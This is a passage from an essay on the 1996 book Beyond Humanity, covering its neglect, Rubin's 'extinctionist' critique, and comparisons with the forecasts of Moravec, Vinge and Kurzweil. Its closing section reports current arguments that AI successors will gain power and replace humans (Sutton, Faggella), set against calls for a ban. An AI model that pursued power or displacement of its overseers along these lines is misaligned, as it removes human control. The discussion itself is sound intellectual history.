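The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how large that gap is. John White and colleagues published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986. Nearly forty years later, nobody had used that map to simulate everything the living worm does. The map doesn't show how strong each connection is, how chemicals that spread beyond the synapses affect the neurons, or how connections change as the animal learns.

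Even a simple model can predict some of what a brain does. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly brain from its wiring and the likely chemical signals of its neurons. They used it to predict which neurons respond to the taste of sugar and set off feeding, and experiments supported many of the predictions. But the model's neurons only added up their inputs and fired at a threshold, and their connections didn't change with experience. The model captured something about how flies feed but didn't include what a particular fly had learned. Personal immortality would require that kind of individual detail, and Chalmers assumes in his arguments for survival that the machine already has it.

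## How was the book received, and where does it stand among the forecasts of its time?

Very few people wrote about *Beyond Humanity*, although its publisher had high hopes for it. The announcement of 12 November 1996, which Enigl forwarded, placed the book "in the tradition of Future Shock and Silent Spring". Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) described people overwhelmed by the pace of change, and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) turned much of the American public against the pesticide DDT. Both were bestsellers, and the publisher wanted similar sales, but the comparison fits the book's argument less well because Toffler and Carson were giving warnings, while Paul and Cox were offering a way to escape death.

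The release carried one endorsement, from Lee Kent Hempfling, the head of Neutronics Technologies. He wrote that Paul and Cox had captured "the very essence of now-based potentials" and that he would refer to the book many times. The publisher apparently had no endorsement from a known scientist.

### The Extropians

Enigl sent the announcement to the Extropians' email list about ten hours after he received it. The Extropians were an American transhumanist group, and few readers could have been better prepared for the book. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, traces the group to 1988, when the philosopher Max More and his friend T. O. Morrow published 50 copies of the magazine *Extropy*. The email list followed in 1991, the first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. The magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved online in 1997. Most members were radical libertarians,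 who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government.

The group's stated aim was to use science, without religion or dogma, to speed up the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form". That is close to what Paul and Cox called cyber-evolution, so the book contained little that was new to these readers. Hans Moravec, whom Goertzel calls an Extropian hero, had published much the same forecast in *Mind Children* in 1988.

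No reply to Enigl is attached to the archived message, though someone on the list may have answered. The book kept at least one admirer, since Leitl posted its opening story to an email list four years later.

### Reviews and awards

There is no known review of the book in a newspaper, library journal or skeptics' magazine. Cox's manuals, by contrast, had received notices in *Byte*, *Control Engineering Practice* and *SIAM Review*. The Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity, a Christian research center, lists *Beyond Humanity* in a bibliography, but only with the sales text from Charles River Media. On the catalogue site Open Library, Charles River Media's edition has one rating, of five stars, and no reviews.

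In his Blurb profile, Cox calls the book "multiple award-winning". He doesn't say which awards it won, who gave them or when, so the claim can't be checked from the profile. The omission is odd, because he mentions Paul's work on *Jurassic Park* in the same sentence.

### Rubin's charge

The only substantial response came in spring 2003, when Charles Rubin, a political scientist at Duquesne University, wrote about the book in the first issue of The New Atlantis. His essay opens with one passage from Moravec and one from Paul and Cox. He calls such writers "extinctionists". They predict that humanity will end, and their "wholehearted advocacy of that result" strikes him most.

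The charge has some support in Moravec's case. Goertzel recounts a 1993 exchange in which the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec how robots would affect society. Moravec replied that this was largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel thinks Moravec was playing devil's advocate, but the reply makes it easy to see why he got the label.

Rubin's evidence against Paul and Cox consists of two quotations. In the first, they predict that a better competitor will crowd people out, but add that this will be "not the end of humanity, only its physical existence" in biological form. A few paragraphs later, Rubin quotes the passage again, writing that the extinctionists consider the "end of humanity … as a biological life form" to be necessary. He has dropped the "not" and replaced "only its physical existence" with an ellipsis. The shortened version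 is partly accurate, since Paul and Cox did expect biological people to disappear, but it omits the point of their sentence, which was to deny that humanity would end.

Rubin introduces the second quotation, "First we suffer, then we die", as a succinct case for human extinction, though someone could say this without wanting humans to go extinct. He then argues that the extinctionists' deeper complaint is about "the tyranny of desire", but he supports this only with quotations from Moravec and Kurzweil.

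The two quotations therefore show that Paul and Cox expected biological humanity to end and thought people had something to gain from it, but not that they wanted people gone. Rubin suspects that nobody would survive the move into a machine, so he could answer that this distinction makes no difference. If he is right about survival, Paul and Cox were recommending extinction by mistake, which is a serious charge but different from the one he made.

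The publisher had itself used the word "extinction". An early listing, with a blurb from Charles River Media that ends "3/96", gives the subtitle as *Cyberdescendants and Virtual Extinction*, probably a working title from the spring of 1996. "Virtual" may be a pun, since the people would go on living in computers. In the blurb, the publisher described the future machines as "more efficient than humans". By November it had removed "extinction" from the cover, but it now called the machines "better than humans", which is a larger claim.

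Most of Rubin's essay is about Moravec and Kurzweil. He challenges the hope that superior machines will be kind by citing Kurzweil's own prediction that about half the robot world's computing power would go to security, which suggests a world full of enemies. Rubin wants people to value what is particular to human life, but he doesn't propose limiting computers. He retells a Jewish story about a pious carter who dies and asks only to go on being a carter in the World to Come. The story is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that everybody wants a better mind, but a weaker answer to someone who is dying young.

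A reader made roughly that objection under the philosopher John Messerly's summary of the essay. The reader called Rubin "Panglossian", because praising the human condition is easy for people who live well in a rich country and harder for the sick and the poor. Messerly (2016), in *Summary of Charles T. Rubin's "Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature"*, names only Kurzweil and Moravec as Rubin's targets, so Paul and Cox were no longer mentioned even in the one debate they had been part of.

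This is only partly fair. Rubin accuses the extinctionists of forgetting the poor, and asks whether their "we" includes a Chinese peasant. He wants progress against hardship, as long as it stays human. But he admits there is no obvious line between treating a disease with drugs and treating it with "smart" nanotechnology, and he doesn't explain where progress would stop being human.

Rubin traces these writers back to Francis Bacon and René Descartes, who wanted science to relieve human misery. He thinks the later writers kept the ambition but lost sight of the people it was meant to help. Winner (2002) had already drawn the same contrast with Bacon and Descartes in *Are Humans Obsolete?*. He wrote that, from the seventeenth century on, mainstream authors had assumed that the growth of knowledge would benefit humanity as a whole.

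### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

By 2010, Paul and Cox were not among the authors usually named for forecasting machine minds. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci (2010) argues that popular books on robotics had taken over the themes of Jewish and Christian apocalypse: a corrupt present, an inevitable transformation, and new bodies for the saved. He treats two books each by Moravec and Kurzweil as the principal texts, and Marvin Minsky, Kevin Warwick, Hugo de Garis and David Levy as supporting authors. He doesn't mention Paul and Cox, even in his references, though their book's combination of mind transfer, immortality and the future of religion would have suited his argument very well.

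Moravec gave the most detailed timetable. *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (Moravec, 1995) began with the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. He compared it with robot vision programs that also detect edges and motion, and estimated that doing its work would take a billion calculations a second. He thought a whole brain would need about ten thousand times as much, or 10^13 calculations a second, the same as his 1988 estimate.

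He then described four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade. From 2000, machines with the brainpower of a reptile would find their way around and handle objects, but repeat their mistakes. In the 2010s, robots at the level of a mammal would learn from reward and punishment, so owners could train them like circus animals. In the 2020s, robots at the level of a primate would rehearse tasks in simulation before trying them. In the 2030s, robots would reason, match people in general competence, and design their own successors.

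Processing power rises from 1,000 MIPS in the first generation to 30 million in the last. That 30,000-fold increase over thirty years almost exactly matches Moravec's assumed pace of a thousandfold every twenty years (1000^1.5 is about 31,600). The timetable is therefore one smooth curve for hardware, plus guesses about what each level of power would make possible. Reasoning came last in those guesses, but programs that could write a competent essay arrived in the early 2020s, before any robot could keep house.

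Moravec was just as specific about what would happen to people. Robots would take over the work, and taxes on robot companies would pay everyone a pension, as voters gradually lowered the retirement age "towards birth". Only humans would vote. Engineers would build the law into the companies' motives, and law-abiding companies would join forces against any that went rogue. People who wanted to turn themselves into machines would receive a severance payment, but would have to give up their legal standing as humans and leave Earth. Moravec didn't expect this arrangement to last. He thought the minds in space would eventually absorb Earth as well, and that its people might continue only as a simulation. There is no record of Paul and Cox setting out a plan in this much detail.

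Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, refused to look that far ahead. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he predicted a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Broderick (2001) explains the reasoning in *Excerpts from The Spike*. Vinge asked what people who had built a machine as intelligent as a person would build five months later, and what the machine itself would build. If each machine helps to design a better one, machines will surpass human intelligence soon after they reach it.

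Vinge expected this by about 2025 or 2030, or perhaps a few decades later if minds turned out to depend on unknown physics in the brain. He thought the result might destroy humanity, and hoped the change would come slowly enough for people to adapt.

Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), relied on what he called the Law of Accelerating Returns. According to Geraci, this law holds that orderly systems, including human culture, grow exponentially, and that the steady doubling of computer power is one example. Kurzweil expected that machines would match human intelligence around 2029 and that no clear distinction between people and computers would remain by 2099.

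| Forecast | Date | Cause | Fate of humans | Welcomed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 and 1995 | 2030s | Ever more capable robots, and competition between companies | A comfortable retirement, then absorption | Yes |
| Vinge, 1993 | About 2025 to 2030 | Machines that design better machines | Unpredictable, possibly extinction | With both hope and fear |
| Paul and Cox, 1996 | Within the lifetime of many people then alive | Cyber-evolution, through computing, neuroscience and nanotechnology | Biological people crowded out, minds continuing in machines | Yes, as an escape from suffering and death |
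| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029, with a merger by 2099 | Exponential growth in technology | Merger with machines | Yes |

Paul and Cox were closest to Moravec on the cause, a contest that biological humans would lose, and closest to Kurzweil in expecting people to benefit. Their date is the vaguest of the four, which makes it the hardest to refute and to remember.

### Why the others became better known

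No source explains why *Beyond Humanity* was overlooked, so any explanation is inference. Having a small publisher probably limited the book's sales and reviews, but it doesn't account for scholars' neglect of the book. Paul and Cox's publisher, Charles River Media, sold computing manuals, while Harvard University Press published *Mind Children* and Viking published Kurzweil. But Vinge became famous with an essay that anyone could read free online, and Geraci cites de Garis's *The Artilect War*, which came from the little-known ETC Publications of Palm Springs.

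An author's standing in the field probably mattered more. Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, with money from NASA and the Defense Department. Kurzweil invented a reading machine for the blind and won the National Medal of Technology. Cox knew how to apply AI in business, but few people outside fuzzy logic had heard of him, and Paul was well known for his work on dinosaurs, not AI.

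Vinge's idea was also easier to promote than cyber-evolution, which is a process with no particular beginning and depends on three technologies. "Singularity" is one word for one event, and people can argue about when it will happen.

Persistence may have mattered most. Moravec and Kurzweil each wrote more than one book on the subject, while Paul and Cox wrote one book together, and Cox's next new book was about data mining. Kurzweil also kept promoting his books. According to Geraci, Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill, appeared in *Rolling Stone*, and helped found Singularity University, which drew more than 1,200 applications for the 40 places in its first graduate program. In Geraci's survey, 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one book of this kind, and Moravec and Kurzweil were by far the most popular authors.

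### The argument over successors today

The idea that people should accept machine successors still has serious defenders. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession is inevitable. He argued that no authority can make all of humanity act as one, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He thinks people can choose to regard such machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

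Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and events business, argues that a machine should succeed humans only if it is a "worthy successor", so capable and so valuable in itself that people should be glad to let it decide the future of life. He thinks it would have to be conscious, for example. He held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco in June 2025. His condition improves on "better and more competitive", because a machine could outcompete humans at everything without meeting it.

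The opponents are more numerous. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI. Their proposal conflicts with the first step in Sutton's argument, because a ban would work only if governments and companies can act together. In November 2026 Kokotajlo was still pressing AI companies to slow down.

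Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the fiercest opponents of building superhuman AI, came from the Extropians. In 2000, Goertzel described him as one of the group's more interesting young members, who hoped to reach the future sooner by writing a simple AI that would make itself smarter and smarter. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book arguing that if anyone builds such a machine with present methods, it will kill everyone on Earth.
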